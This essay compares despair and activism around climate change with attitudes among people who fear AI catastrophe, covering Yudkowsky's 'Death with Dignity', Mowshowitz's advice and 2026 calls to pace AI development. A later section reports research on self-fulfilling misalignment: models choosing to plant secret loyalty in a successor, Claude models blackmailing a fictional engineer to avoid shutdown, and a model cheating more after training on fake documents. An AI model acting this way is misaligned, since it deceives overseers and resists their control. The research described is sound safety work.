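For *Clarifying the nature of the association between eco-anxiety, wellbeing and pro-environmental behaviour*, Hogg, Stanley and colleagues (2024) surveyed 476 Australians and measured the parts of climate anxiety separately. People who brooded on the problem, or who were anxious about their own impact on the planet, did more for the environment. People whose anxiety showed in their mood and behaviour had poorer mental health. When Hogg and colleagues questioned 161 people again two weeks later, they found early signs that the brooding came before the symptoms.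 The brooding that keeps campaigners active may therefore later make them ill, though two weeks is far too short to tell.

None of these studies measured activist burnout, in which exhausted people stop believing in the work and withdraw. Research on it comes largely from other movements. For *Fighting racism, battling burnout* (2019), Paul Gorski interviewed 30 American racial justice activists and sorted the causes of their burnout into four groups: their own emotions and temperament, the structural conditions they worked under, backlash against them, and how other activists treated them. A questionnaire about climate anxiety would measure at most the first. If an activist leaves because her colleagues bully her, a workshop about grief would not solve the problem.

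The climate studies suggest some ways activism could become exhausting. In the Belgian diaries, people who had acted in an environmentally friendly way one day tended to be angrier the next. Contreras and colleagues didn't expect this and see it as a possible warning about doing too much. They connect it with research on people who commit heavily to causes where change is slow. Activists also have to read bad news as part of the work. The link between climate anxiety and poor wellbeing is also stronger in groups that identify more closely with the environment, which presumably include most climate campaigners.

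Many therapists and writers recommend action as a remedy for climate anxiety, and some activists say it works for them. Schwartz and colleagues (2022), in *Climate change anxiety and mental health*, surveyed fewer than 300 American students and found partial support for this. Climate anxiety was less strongly associated with symptoms of depression among students who took part in collective action, but private action made no such difference. The likely reasons are that collective action gives people company and a feeling that somebody is dealing with the problem.

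*The relationships among nature connectedness, climate anxiety, climate action, climate knowledge, and mental health* found that people who took more individual climate action were less distressed, while people who took more collective action were more distressed. An earlier study, done after severe bushfires, found the same.

The two results can both be true. Suppose students outside any campaign score 4 for depression if their climate anxiety is low and 10 if it is high, while campaigners score 8 and 9. If each group has equal numbers of calm and anxious students, the campaigners are more depressed on average (8.5 against 7). But anxious campaigners score only one point higher than calm ones, while the gap among other students is six points. The study of nature connectedness compared average depression, and Schwartz and colleagues measured something like the difference between those gaps.

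Neither shows that campaigning protects anyone. Distressed people may be more likely to join a campaign, which would make campaigning look more harmful than it is. Anxious people who become depressed may drop out, which would make those who remain look resilient. McLean, who tracked changes over time, found no sign that doing more made people less anxious later, but her participants were members of the public and most of the behaviour she measured was private.

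Sippori and Soroker asked a more relevant group, 224 people who were mostly members of environmental organisations, about their anxiety and personal and collective action. Their study is also correlational, and it is unlikely to include people who had already left such organisations.

For now, Contreras and colleagues sensibly advise therapists to find out whether environmental action restores or harms a particular client before prescribing it. A lonely student who has never met anyone else who worries about the climate might benefit from joining a group, but a treasurer who has spent three years answering the group's emails at midnight might benefit more from handing the job to someone else.

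## Despair and motivation among people who expect AI catastrophe

Most of the best-known people who assign a high probability to an AI catastrophe have not given up. Some admit to exhaustion, and Eliezer Yudkowsky has proposed a way to keep working with almost no hope, but they have continued to publish and campaign. Because they chose to speak in public, their example can't show how many others lost heart and left quietly. Fatalism also appears in the AI debate, often as a reason to build advanced AI rather than to do nothing.

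### "Death with Dignity"

On 1 April 2022 Yudkowsky announced that MIRI, his research institute, had a new strategy called "Death with Dignity". The title was an April Fools' joke, but the argument was serious. He wrote that humanity was not going to solve the alignment problem (how to make a very capable AI pursue the goals its makers intend), or even try very hard. He thought the chance of survival was so low that doubling it would only take it "from 0% to 0%".

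*MIRI's "Death with Dignity" in 60 seconds*, a short restatement of Yudkowsky's argument, explains that people who care about a goal but see no decent chance of achieving it often do nothing, instead of trying whatever has the best chance. They may lie in bed depressed or spend a tech salary on short-term pleasures. Changing one's own psychology would be the ideal solution, but it is very hard. Yudkowsky's solution was to keep the gloomy belief and change the goal from saving humanity to helping it die with a little more dignity.

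He measured dignity by the odds of survival, meaning the chance of survival divided by the chance of extinction. Strictly, he used the logarithm of the odds, so every doubling of the odds counts as one unit:

| Chance of survival | After the odds double | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.2% | 0.1 |
| 1% | 2% | 1 |
| 10% | 18% | 8 |
| 50% | 67% | 17 |

On this scale, a researcher who thinks survival is very unlikely gets as much credit for doubling the odds as one who thinks the chances are even. She can still use the scale to choose between two projects if she knows what each would achieve, because the project that raises the odds more also raises the chance of survival more. But it could mislead her about how much of her life to give to the work, since doubling the odds adds about 0.1 percentage points to a 0.1% chance of survival and about 17 points to a 50% chance.

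Yudkowsky wrote that he had fought hardest when survival seemed about 50% likely, and had burned himself out to some degree. By 2022 he was taking some time off and trying a little less hard.

Yudkowsky said it would be ridiculous to read his post as advice to accept death and stop fighting. He also warned readers against assuming that a clever scheme will work because everyone is doomed if it doesn't. He argued that people who make one such assumption tend to make more, and soon they are planning for a world that doesn't exist. He thought that if his gloomy view turned out to be wrong in some helpful way, only people who still saw the situation accurately could take advantage of it. For the same reason, he opposed lying to keep people's spirits up. Joanna Macy also starts with a clear view of reality, but she asks people what they hope for, while Yudkowsky told them not to set their hearts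 on surviving.

Many readers disliked the "dying with dignity" framing. Jeffrey Ladish, in *Don't die with dignity; instead play to your outs*, did not dispute the aim of raising the odds of survival, but objected that the phrase sounded "demotivating and depressing" and would not help him do it. He suggested an alternative from card games, where a losing player's "outs" are the cards that could still win her the game. She works out what they are and plays so that she will win if she draws one. This is good advice for a player who knows the deck, but people working on AI don't know which possibilities remain, so they can easily mistake a favourite scheme for an out, which is the error Yudkowsky warned against.

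Another reader wrote that the slogan felt like giving up and that he would not fight nearly as hard for dignity as for survival. One said the post had brought him to tears and asked for guidance on mental health. Another said it had finally convinced him to work on alignment, because he realised he couldn't rely on the experts to solve the problem. A colleague of Yudkowsky's suggested that people try several attitudes and keep whichever worked for them. Nobody counted how many readers reacted in each way, so the comments show only that the same gloomy message can discourage some people and motivate others.

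Secular Solstice's *Dying Outside Part 2*, a speech for a non-religious midwinter gathering, treats despair as an error of reasoning. It argues that people should change their beliefs exactly as much as the evidence warrants, and that those who despair change them too much. The speaker thinks humanity's chances are pretty good. His argument answers people who exaggerate the danger, but it doesn't help someone whose low estimate of those chances is a fair reading of the evidence.

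MIRI itself did not give up. In a 2024 strategy update, it said that policy and communications would probably take priority over research. In 2025 Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which ends with chapters called "Shut It Down" and "Where There's Life, There's Hope". They call for an international ban on building superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human. They point out that people once had good reason to expect a nuclear war, and that others worked to prevent it. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson praised the book's use of history in his review, but he is much less confident of doom than they are.

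In November 2026 MIRI's Aaron Scher was still making the case for political action, on a programme described in TVW's *The AI Regulation Debate* (2026). So Yudkowsky and his colleagues had lost hope of preventing catastrophe through technical research and turned to politics.

### Guilt, savings and children

Soares had written about morale years earlier in "Replacing Guilt", a series of essays from the mid-2010s. He argues that guilt is a poor source of motivation and that people work better for something they care about than for something they think they ought to do. "Detach the Grim-o-Meter" tells readers not to let their mood follow the state of the world, because the world will still be full of terrible problems tomorrow and they would be grim every day. "Rest in Motion" criticises the idea that people must finish their work before they can rest. There will always be more work, so he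 recommends a pace that they can keep up.

His advice separates how likely a person thinks catastrophe is from how she feels. She can put the risk at 60% and still enjoy dinner with friends, because being miserable would not reduce it. It is unclear whether people can learn to do this from essays.

The writer Zvi Mowshowitz gives more practical advice in *AI: Practical Advice for the Worried* (2023). He thinks it very likely that AI would destroy everything of value if people built human-level AI soon, but he doubts that people will certainly build it in his lifetime. His main claim is that a normal life is worth living even for someone with a very high estimate of doom, partly because a normal future could still happen and partly because being unprepared for one is stressful. He answers specific questions:

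- Should I save for retirement? Yes, mostly. Savings are useful in many possible futures, and in the United States a person who needs the money early can usually withdraw it for a 10% penalty plus tax.
- Should I borrow heavily and never repay? No, apart from a mortgage. A loan due in 2033 is a serious problem if the world is still there in 2033.
- Should I have children? Yes, because their lives are worth living even if the world then ends.
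- Should I just enjoy myself? Only a little more than usual. He thinks living for pleasure feels empty within a year or so.
- Should I tell my children they may not grow up? He would not hide the risk from them, but stressing it would only upset them.

A woman who puts the chance of extinction by 2035 at 40% still has, by her own estimate, a 60% chance of needing a pension. Her friends and employer will also judge her by how she behaves now. If she empties her savings, she gets a few pleasant holidays but will be poor if extinction doesn't come.

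Mowshowitz also warns people who want to help. He thinks those who go into AI to make it safer usually end up making it more capable. He recalls people who took drastic positions that made little physical sense and had spread largely between acquaintances, and he tells readers to consider whether the same is happening to them.

None of this advice is based on studies, and Mowshowitz admits that people differ. The advice also depends on how much time is left. In 2023 he wrote that even the most extreme forecasts he had seen, with doom likely within a decade, left enough time for people to suffer the consequences of reckless choices. Some people now expect a decisive moment within a year or two. They have less reason to save for a pension, but they may still have reason not to exhaust themselves, in case they are wrong. Mowshowitz has since become a little more cheerful. In his newsletter for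 Thanksgiving 2026, *AI #196*, he was thankful "that we are not dead yet, nor do we yet seem doomed", and for the growing number of people joining the effort.

### Incentives and apocalyptic stories

Some critics think the gloom itself needs a psychological explanation. In *The Psychology of AI Doom*, a letter in The Batch, Andrew Ng, the computer scientist who founded DeepLearning.AI, argues that people in AI have several incentives to frighten the public. A company can use fear to get governments to regulate its competitors, including those that release their models openly. It can also use fear to present itself as the safe alternative, or to impress investors, who may think a technology powerful enough to destroy the world is valuable. Some people could also make money by selling help with the regulations that follow.

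Ng also describes a psychological process in which someone gives a mild warning about AI, receives attention and praise, and then gives a stronger one. After several such steps, the wish to be consistent with earlier statements leads them to continue. This is plausible, and it could affect people who are entirely sincere.

In *Dreaming of the End of the World*, the philosopher Neil Levy starts from the long history of failed prophecies. People enjoy apocalyptic stories, so they may find predictions of disaster more convincing than they should. Levy thinks many of those who say they believe such stories are really absorbed in make-believe. He points out that they rely on obviously weak evidence and don't act on what they say. In an Ipsos poll in May 2012, 8% of people worldwide named December 2012, when the Mayan calendar reset, as the date of the apocalypse, but few of them seem to have lost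 sleep over it or taken out loans they never expected to repay.

Climate scientists pass Levy's test. Hostile critics examine their evidence closely, and some of the scientists are anxious or have decided against having children. Levy says it is probably too soon to judge whether the experts who predict an AI catastrophe pass it.

In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, resigned from Anthropic and wrote that people building AI believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". He had been there for four months, and employees must stay for six to receive any shares, according to Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all' gave up*. So money can't easily explain his warning, though attention might, since his post drew more than 125 million views. He also said that senior colleagues were more frightened in private than in public, whereas a marketing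 campaign would produce the opposite.

Levy's test is harder to apply to AI than he suggests, as Mowshowitz's advice shows. Someone who was sure the world would end in December 2012 had no reason to repay a loan due in 2013, but someone who thinks there is a 30% chance of catastrophe within twenty years has good reasons to repay her loans and save for old age. Living an ordinary life is therefore no sign that she is pretending to believe this. Whether she does anything about the danger would be better evidence.

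Ng's incentives are mixed too. A company that sells AI may gain from calming regulators, and someone who has spent years dismissing the risk also wants to be consistent. Yann LeCun, formerly chief AI scientist at Meta, thinks centralised control of AI is the biggest danger. If he is right, large companies could benefit from rules justified by fear, but that has no bearing on whether extinction is likely. Ng largely accepts this, writing that anyone's motives are hard to guess and that arguments about the substance matter most.

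### What worried people did in 2026

To find out whether high estimates of the risk lead people to quit or to act, researchers would need to record people's estimates and what those same people did afterwards. The events of 2026 provide only examples, though many of them.

In July, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement asking the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace" the automation of AI research. The signatories included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. The number later rose to nearly 1,400, according to Scripps News' *‘Gambling with our lives’*. The signatories asked for the means to slow down, not an immediate slowdown, so the title of ABC11's *Employees at the world’s biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown*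 (2026) goes further than the statement.

The statement is modest evidence about despair. Signing takes a minute, and Anthropic's staff risked little because their chief executive had also signed. The text doesn't estimate the chance of catastrophe, so some signatories may think the chance is small. But more than a thousand people who understand the technology evidently thought that governments could do something useful. Leo Gao of OpenAI described "a deadly race towards an intelligence explosion" and concluded that companies and countries must coordinate to slow it down.

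Quitting can also be a way to act. International Business Times' *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits, Warning AI Builders Fear It Could Kill Us* reports that Coxon left Anthropic because he did not want to be part of the race, then gave interviews and suggested a temporary ban on improving the capabilities of models. Evan Hubinger, who stayed at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was right about the danger and that the company had no plan yet for aligning a superintelligence. Anthropic's founders had themselves left OpenAI over safety and started a company that they thought would be more responsible. People with similar fears have campaigned from outside, worked on the problem from inside and built a competitor, so their estimates of the risk do not explain why they chose differently.

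In September Amodei published an essay, "We Must Pace the Frontier". He wants to slow AI development, but not stop it, until safety research catches up. He would first place independent evaluators inside the companies, with much the same access as employees. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk joined his call the same day, according to Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements*. The law firm warns that US antitrust law may treat an agreement between competitors to slow down as an illegal restriction of output, so the companies may need the government's help.

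By late November OpenAI had published figures showing how its models' ability to predict text had improved over time. According to Mowshowitz, OpenAI called on other companies to do the same and proposed using the figures to measure the pace of progress. His newsletter also mentioned two new OpenAI models. Amodei's call had at least led to proposals, but companies were still releasing more capable systems.

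Outside the companies, fewer people have acted. New Humanist's *He who fights monsters and AI* found little public protest about superintelligence, even from a committed minority. Exceptions include the campaign group PauseAI, which holds demonstrations, and Guido Reichstadter, who went on hunger strike outside Anthropic's office in San Francisco in September 2025. The small number of protesters doesn't show that despair stops people from protesting, because most people may never have thought much about the risk or may not believe in it.

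### "Someone else will build it"

The nearest equivalent of climate doomism in AI is the claim that someone will build dangerous systems whatever anyone else does. People have used versions of it to justify very different things:

| Who | Claim | What it justifies |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, as Coxon describes it | Nobody else will act responsibly | Building the technology first, despite the risk |
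| OpenAI, in its 2025 safety framework | A competitor may release a high-risk system without safeguards | Possibly relaxing its own requirements |
| Yudkowsky in 2022 | If two leading companies stopped, another would destroy the world about a year later | Working for "dignity" instead of survival |
| Gao in 2026 | No company will stop alone | Coordinating a slowdown |

Anthropic once promised to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. In February 2026 it dropped that promise, and it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). This makes sense if a pause by one company would hand the lead to a less careful one. It also makes Anthropic's restraint depend on its competitors' progress as well as on how dangerous its own models are.

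Computer scientist Cal Newport mocks this reasoning in *Dear AI Companies*. He imagines Ford announcing that its trucks may burst into flames, but that it can do nothing as long as "less cautious" carmakers exist. The parody is funny but a little unfair. Ford could make its customers safer by no longer selling dangerous trucks, whatever other companies did, but Anthropic's employees could still die because of someone else's system even if Anthropic stopped building AI.

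Even if no company will stop alone, it may still be possible to stop them all. Suppose two companies would both prefer a joint slowdown to a race, but each would rather race than slow down alone. If each expects the other to race, both will race, and both predictions will come true. They come true only because the companies act on them, so they are poor evidence that the race is inevitable. If independent inspectors showed each company that the other had slowed, both could slow down.

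Inspection would not be enough if one company preferred to race even after the other had stopped. A government would then have to enforce the limit, and if the companies were in different countries, several governments would have to agree. In *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own* (2026), podcast host Luisa Rodriguez explains that a company might prefer to race because its competitors can win customers, investors and researchers each week that it holds back. She also reports that OpenAI paused its biggest training run for a few weeks to tighten security. Companies do sometimes slow down alone despite the disadvantage, though OpenAI later released the model even after its testers said they couldn't tell whether it was safe.

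Yudkowsky made one of the most fatalistic claims in the table, but he has since campaigned for governments to stop anyone from building superintelligence. That only makes sense if he thinks a ban has some chance of working. People can change their minds about what action can achieve without becoming more optimistic about the technology.

### Distress among the worried

Yudkowsky described burning out, and the reader who cried over his post asked for help. Coxon said his colleagues at Anthropic spoke of "crunch time" and the "endgame", which suggests a stressful place to work. These personal accounts don't show how common such feelings are among people who work on AI safety, or whether these workers are more exhausted than other people with demanding jobs.

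Polls of the public measure concern about AI, but people can be concerned without being distressed, so the results can't be compared with scores on a climate anxiety questionnaire. YouGov found that the share of Britons who ranked AI among the three most likely causes of human extinction rose from 7% in 2022 to 17% in 2023, according to New Humanist. In 2024, 39% of Americans told YouGov they were concerned that AI might end the human race. Rodriguez reports that two-thirds of Americans think AI is moving too fast.

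In The Batch's *Exaggerated Fear of AI Is Causing Real Harm*, Ng claims that worry about extinction also does harm by scaring young people away from careers in AI. If so, they are not necessarily despairing. A student who thinks the technology is dangerous may refuse to help build it and go into law or politics to restrain it instead. A survey that only counted the students who avoided AI careers would not distinguish her from one who had decided that nothing was worth doing.

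## Which lessons from the climate movement apply to AI catastrophe

Most of what the climate movement has learned about motivating people applies to AI catastrophe, but its best argument against despair does not. Climate scientists can truthfully say that every fraction of a degree matters, however bad the forecast. Extinction can't be partly prevented, only made less likely. The campaign against nuclear weapons in the 1980s is a closer match in this respect. Its activists were only somewhat more frightened than other people, but they were much more likely to believe that citizens could prevent nuclear war.

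### Graded harm and all-or-nothing harm

Suppose the world is heading for 3 °C of warming and a campaign helps to hold it to 2.9 °C. Fewer people die in heatwaves and fewer harvests fail. If each extra tenth of a degree does more harm than the last, the same campaign helps more in a world heading for 3 °C than in one heading for 2 °C, so a climate pessimist has more reason to act than an optimist.

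With extinction, how much an effort achieves may depend on how likely survival was to begin with. Take an effort that multiplies the odds of survival by about 1.105, which raises their natural logarithm by 0.1. Yudkowsky's "dignity" scale would give the same credit for this at any starting point, but the gain in probability varies a great deal:

| Chance of survival before | Chance after | Gain in percentage points |
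|---|---|---|
| 50% | 52.5% | 2.5 |
| 10% | 10.9% | 0.9 |
| 1% | 1.1% | 0.1 |
| 0.1% | 0.11% | 0.01 |

The gain is roughly 0.1 × p × (1 − p), where p is the chance of survival. It is as small for someone who puts survival at 99% as for someone who puts it at 1%. On this model, the work is worth most to people who put survival near 50%.

Effort may not work this way, though. Imagine a 10% chance that governments sign a treaty against building superintelligence, after which survival depends on whether inspectors can catch cheats. Better inspection raises the chance that the treaty holds from 50% to 60%. If humanity has no chance of surviving without a treaty, its overall chance of survival goes from 5% to 6%. If it has a 90% chance without one, its overall chance goes from 86% to 87%. The gain is one percentage point either way, so pessimism about what happens without a treaty is no reason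 to stop working on inspection.

Pessimism weakens the case for acting most when several things must all go right. Suppose survival needs a treaty, a technical solution and careful companies, and someone can raise the chance of the treaty from 50% to 60%. If the other two are each 90% likely, she raises the chance of survival by about 8 percentage points. If they are each 10% likely, she raises it by 0.1 points. How much she can help therefore depends on why she is pessimistic as well as how pessimistic she is.

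Giving up makes sense if nothing people do could change the chance of survival, or if the change would be too small to justify the effort. Suppose 10,000 people together multiply the odds of survival by 1.105. With eight billion people alive and a 1% chance of survival, they save an average of about 800 expected lives each. If the chance is 0.1%, as Roman Yampolskiy's 99.9% estimate of doom implies, they still save about 80 each. The whole group's effort saves less than one expected life only when the chance of survival falls to around one in a billion.

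These figures are invented, and some people reasonably doubt that a tiny chance of saving everyone is as good as saving a few for certain. An effort can also backfire, as Mowshowitz thinks AI safety work often does. But by this calculation, only an extremely pessimistic forecast would justify despair by itself.

Many other AI harms come in degrees. AI might put a tenth or a third of workers out of a job, and an engineered disease might kill a thousand people or a hundred million. The climate argument applies fully to these harms, because each reduction helps whatever the forecast. It also applies to the timing of extinction. Even someone certain of extinction has a reason to delay it, since one more year gives eight billion people another year of life.

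### Other differences between climate change and AI

*Notes from the other existential risk*, a 2026 essay by Dahlgren, who has spent a career on climate change, draws five lessons for AI safety and then lists places where the comparison fails. One difference is that climate scientists spent years building a consensus that reassured policymakers, whereas people working on AI safety are still trying to build one and may run out of time. Dahlgren also thinks the effects of advanced AI, such as those on the labour market, are less well understood than those of climate change.

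A climate campaigner can therefore point to measured warming and a United Nations panel, while an AI campaigner has to argue the case herself. She can build on existing public concern, though. According to Dahlgren, half of American adults were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life in September 2025, up from 37% in 2021.

The two movements also differ in their timescales. If a campaign against a coal plant fails, the campaigners can fight the next one, although the failure adds some warming. Someone who expects a decisive moment in AI within a few years may get only one or two attempts, so slow methods, such as training young scientists or building a party, look less useful to her, and overwork looks more reasonable. But she will need those slow methods if that moment comes later than she expects.

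Billions of people cause emissions, but only a handful of companies and perhaps one or two dozen states matter most in advanced AI. The essayist thinks this might make AI the easier problem, at least for now. A regulator could supervise five companies much more easily than a billion drivers. Max Tegmark, a physicist whom Dahlgren quotes, puts the chance of losing control above 90% if companies remain free to release superintelligence without approval from a regulator like the US Food and Drug Administration.

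Because only a few people make the decisions about AI, most people can also do less about its risks than about climate change. Giving up chatbots hardly changes the chance of extinction, whereas a person who stops flying does cut emissions slightly. Few people can do technical safety research, so most can affect AI risk only through politics. That makes climate studies of petitions and letters more relevant than studies of recycling.

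AI's expected benefits make it harder to persuade people to accept restraint. Fossil fuels heat homes and feed billions of people through fertiliser, so the essayist understates their benefits by writing that nobody ever claimed they would cure cancer. The main difference is that climate campaigners can offer a replacement, since solar panels and coal plants both make electricity. AI campaigners ask people to wait for benefits that perhaps no other technology can provide, though narrower AI systems might supply some of them.

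People disagree more about whether a solution already exists. Dahlgren thinks political will is the main obstacle, and in support she quotes Buck Shlegeris of the AI safety group Redwood Research, who says researchers now know of about 40 measures, none of which seems very hard, that would probably remove much of the risk from misaligned AI. But researchers at Anthropic still call aligning superintelligent AI an unsolved problem. If Shlegeris is right, the lessons of climate politics apply almost directly, because campaigners need to get known measures adopted. If the problem is unsolved, they first need to gain time for research.

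### Whether talk of doom can change AI systems

Talking about dangerous AI, unlike talking about floods, could conceivably make the danger worse, because companies train language models on text that includes stories of murderous machines and essays on how an AI might deceive its makers. A model learns to continue text in typical ways, so it may learn to act like the AIs in its training text. This is called self-fulfilling misalignment. Alex Turner, a former Google DeepMind researcher who has done much to draw attention to the idea, called it "pretty hypothetical" in Transformer's *Why AI reading science fiction could be a problem*.

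Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested the idea in *Alignment Pretraining* by training four versions of a small model from scratch, varying only the text about AI in their training data. They gave the models thousands of scenarios with two options, one misaligned. In one scenario, an AI designing its successor could secretly build in loyalty to itself. The documents added to the training data made up about 1% of the text and described AIs in situations like those in some of the scenarios.

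| What the model read | Misaligned choices, questions like the added documents | Misaligned choices, other questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Web text with most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Web text plus documents about AIs behaving badly | 51% | 40% |
| Web text plus documents about AIs behaving well | 9% | 6% |

Removing the discussion of AI made a clear difference, but the filter took out neutral and favourable text as well as talk of doom, so we can't tell how much the doom contributed. Adding bad examples raised misaligned choices by six points on the matching questions and not at all on the others. Those additions came to about 5.5 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), or roughly two million essays of 2,000 words, so one more essay would make no measurable difference.

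Companies train models further after this stage to make them helpful and safe. When Tice and colleagues did the same, the model trained on the bad examples made fewer misaligned choices than the one trained on ordinary text. They suggest that a model may be easier to steer away from bad behaviour once it has learned to recognise it. But when they added the bad examples only near the end of the first stage, some of the harm lasted. The study used small models, multiple-choice questions and fairly simple safety training, so the results may not hold for the systems people use.

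In tests in 2025, Anthropic's Claude models sometimes blackmailed a fictional engineer to avoid being shut down. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) attribute this largely to a gap in Anthropic's safety training. That training had consisted almost entirely of conversations, so when the model had to act on its own with software tools, it fell back on expectations from text it had been trained on earlier, which they think was "most likely" science fiction. Training on documents about the model's intended principles and stories about well-behaved AIs cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, even though the stories were not about blackmail.

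The press reported a simpler version. The Next Web (2026) quoted Anthropic's researchers as blaming "internet text that portrays AI as evil", and Leistner (2026) put the claim in the headline *Anthropic says ‘evil AI’ stories were responsible for Claude’s blackmail attempts*. Futurism mocked the company for blaming the internet at large. The experiments show only that good stories help, not that the model would have behaved well if it had never read the bad ones.

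Some people have told the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group that wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, to stop describing AI takeovers because doing so might cause one. The group replies in *We aren't worried about misalignment as self-fulfilling prophecy* that safety training shapes a model more than the text it was trained on earlier, and that Claude 4 does not behave like the Terminator. Claude 4 is a poor example, because it was among the models that resorted to blackmail in situations their safety training had not prepared them for.

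The group also cites better evidence, a 2025 Anthropic experiment (Hu and colleagues) that trained Claude on fake documents saying it often cheated at tasks. Claude then cheated more, but further training that addressed its behaviour removed most of the effect. The group also argues that if the danger is real, companies can filter such text out of their training data, which is much easier than persuading everyone to stop discussing AI risk.

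Adding good examples to the training data also looks promising, though researchers disagree about when to do it. In *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026) inserted short comments about values into a tenth of a model's training documents. Models trained on the comments from the start made fewer misaligned choices in unfamiliar dilemmas, but models trained on them only at the end did not. Earlier, Tice and colleagues had found that late additions gave most of the benefit.

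Documents do not solve every problem either. In *Shallow Beliefs* (2026), researchers used them to teach a model that cheating in training was compatible with good behaviour, hoping that learning to cheat would then not corrupt the rest of its conduct. The model adopted the belief, but the belief did not protect the rest of its conduct.

Warning the public carries a small risk, which companies can reduce further. Staying silent would do much more harm, because voters and governments can't respond to a danger that nobody describes.

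### Lessons that apply

The lesson that hope should be aimed at action applies to AI too, because the climate findings on hope and efficacy concern how people decide what to do and don't depend on whether the harm comes in degrees. But AI campaigners have fewer victories to cite. The most effective message in Goldwert's megastudy mentioned a movement that had helped to pass a major law. Campaigners against superintelligence can't yet say that, but they can accurately describe smaller successes, such as more than a thousand employees of AI companies asking for the means to slow down.

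Distress about an AI catastrophe should not be treated as an illness. A man who thinks there is a 20% chance that AI will kill his children has good reason to be upset, and a doctor can take him seriously without agreeing with his estimate. As with climate anxiety, he should get help if he can't sleep or work, and his distress doesn't mean that he will act.

One lesson is not to stake everything on a date. When 2024 exceeded the 1.5 °C limit, the essayist writes, the climate movement had to explain hastily that all was not lost. Forecasts of when AI will match or surpass humans create the same problem. If campaigners make 2030 sound like the deadline and nothing terrible happens by then, the public may stop listening, even though that would not prove a 30% estimate of the risk wrong. If an alarming system appears in 2030, some supporters may decide they have lost. The essayist suggests looking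 for preparations that would help under any forecast.

Thresholds are harder to avoid when talking about AI, because extinction would be a real one and nobody knows which AI system would cross it. A legal limit set well short of the suspected threshold could be very useful, as the temperature targets were. Campaigners should describe the limit as a safety margin that people have chosen, so that if a company crosses it, the public doesn't conclude that all is lost.

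A crisis alone will not bring rapid change. The essayist cites Roman Krznaric, who argues that it also takes a disruptive movement and ready ideas. Hurricane Sandy in 2012 and Pakistan's floods in 2022 did not produce change on the scale of the problem. When OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face in 2026, the essayist saw people react with shock, accept the reassurance that OpenAI had switched off safeguards for a test, and then move on. That account may be too gloomy, since company leaders did call for a slower pace in the following months. Still, AI policy has plenty of proposals but no mass movement, and advocates can build one without waiting for a disaster.

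### Lessons that apply in part

The climate movement's lesson that collective work helps people applies to AI where the work is political. Joining others gives people company and evidence that someone else cares, whatever the cause. A local climate group can also insulate a school. A local AI group has no equivalent project, but it can write to representatives, question candidates and support a union that wants a say over AI at work. A group that only reads frightening forecasts together may leave people worse off, so organisers should have a task ready before they recruit.

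Campaigners can also talk about everyday harms, which the essayist thinks finally got people to care about the climate. In an Anthropic survey, 64% of people were worried about losing jobs and only 27% about rogue AI. Talking about everyday harms is a good way to win attention, but a law to protect children from chatbots may do nothing to prevent extinction, whereas closing a coal plant cleans the neighbours' air and also cuts emissions. Campaigners who want to reduce both everyday harms and the risk of extinction should choose measures that do both, such as independent tests before a company releases a system.

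People can adapt to a danger without giving up on preventing it, but adaptation can't replace prevention. Al Gore wrote in 1992 that believing people could adapt to almost anything was "a kind of laziness". He had changed his mind by 2008, but adaptation still gets too little money. The essayist fears that AI safety will neglect adaptation too, and quotes researchers at the institute GovAI, who argue that it will get harder to control which AI systems exist as more developers become able to build them. Better defences against cyberattacks and engineered diseases, and support for people who lose their jobs, would limit the harms that come in degrees. Some defences would also make extinction less likely by closing off one of the ways it could happen. But nobody can adapt to extinction, so the case for adaptation is weaker there than it is for warming.

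It also helps to ask who gains from fatalism, though gaining from it doesn't prove that someone promotes it. A company that says someone else will build superintelligence anyway clearly benefits if people believe it. The essayist suspects that talk of an arms race with China suits American laboratories that would rather avoid strict rules at home. Ng points out that companies can also gain from frightening people. Anyone who accuses AI companies of promoting fatalism needs the kind of documents that Mann never produced about oil companies.

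Many climate campaigners wrote China off after it helped to sink the Copenhagen summit in 2009. It now makes more than 80% of the world's solar panels and installs more renewable power than all other countries combined, though it remains the largest emitter. The essayist concludes that AI campaigners should not dismiss China as a partner. This is sensible advice, but China makes money by selling solar panels, and it would have to give something up to slow down AI. An agreement on AI would also depend much more on inspection than one on climate.

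Group practices for grief may help some people, but nobody has tested them on people worried about AI. Macy developed hers for people afraid of nuclear war, which, like extinction from AI, was entirely a future danger. Practices for mourning things already gone, such as a glacier or a forest, fit AI badly. People who fear AI have mostly lost a future they expected, and a group should not encourage them to treat that loss as certain. Even for climate change, there is little evidence that such groups keep people active.

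### The argument that does not apply

Climate scientists can truthfully say it is not too late to limit warming because they have modelled what happens when emissions stop. No model can show how much more AI development humanity can survive, so a scientist who says there is still time to prevent an AI catastrophe, or that there is not, is giving an opinion.

A weaker reply is that nobody knows it is too late, and as Solnit argues, not knowing leaves room to act. Past emissions have committed the world to higher seas, whereas Kutasov and colleagues judged in May 2026 that AI failures such as blackmail did not yet pose catastrophic risks, because models were not capable enough. If that is still so, people could in principle avoid the whole harm by never building a dangerous system. But chips and published methods make each new system easier to build, so a pause would not remove the danger,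 while reaching net zero should roughly stop warming.

### What set anti-nuclear activists apart

Americans in the 1980s lived with a threat that most of them expected to kill them if it came. In Fiske (1987), in *People's Reactions to Nuclear War*, the psychologist Susan Fiske reviewed research on how they responded. What set activists apart was a sense of political efficacy and how often they thought about the issue. Fiske (1986), in *Adult Beliefs, Feelings, and Actions Regarding Nuclear War*, which draws on more than 50 studies, gives more detail:

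| Group | How likely is nuclear war? | Can citizens help prevent it? | Would I survive it? | Worry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary citizens | Possible but not very likely | No | No | Seldom |
| Anti-nuclear activists | More likely than others think, in most studies | Yes | No | Often more than others |
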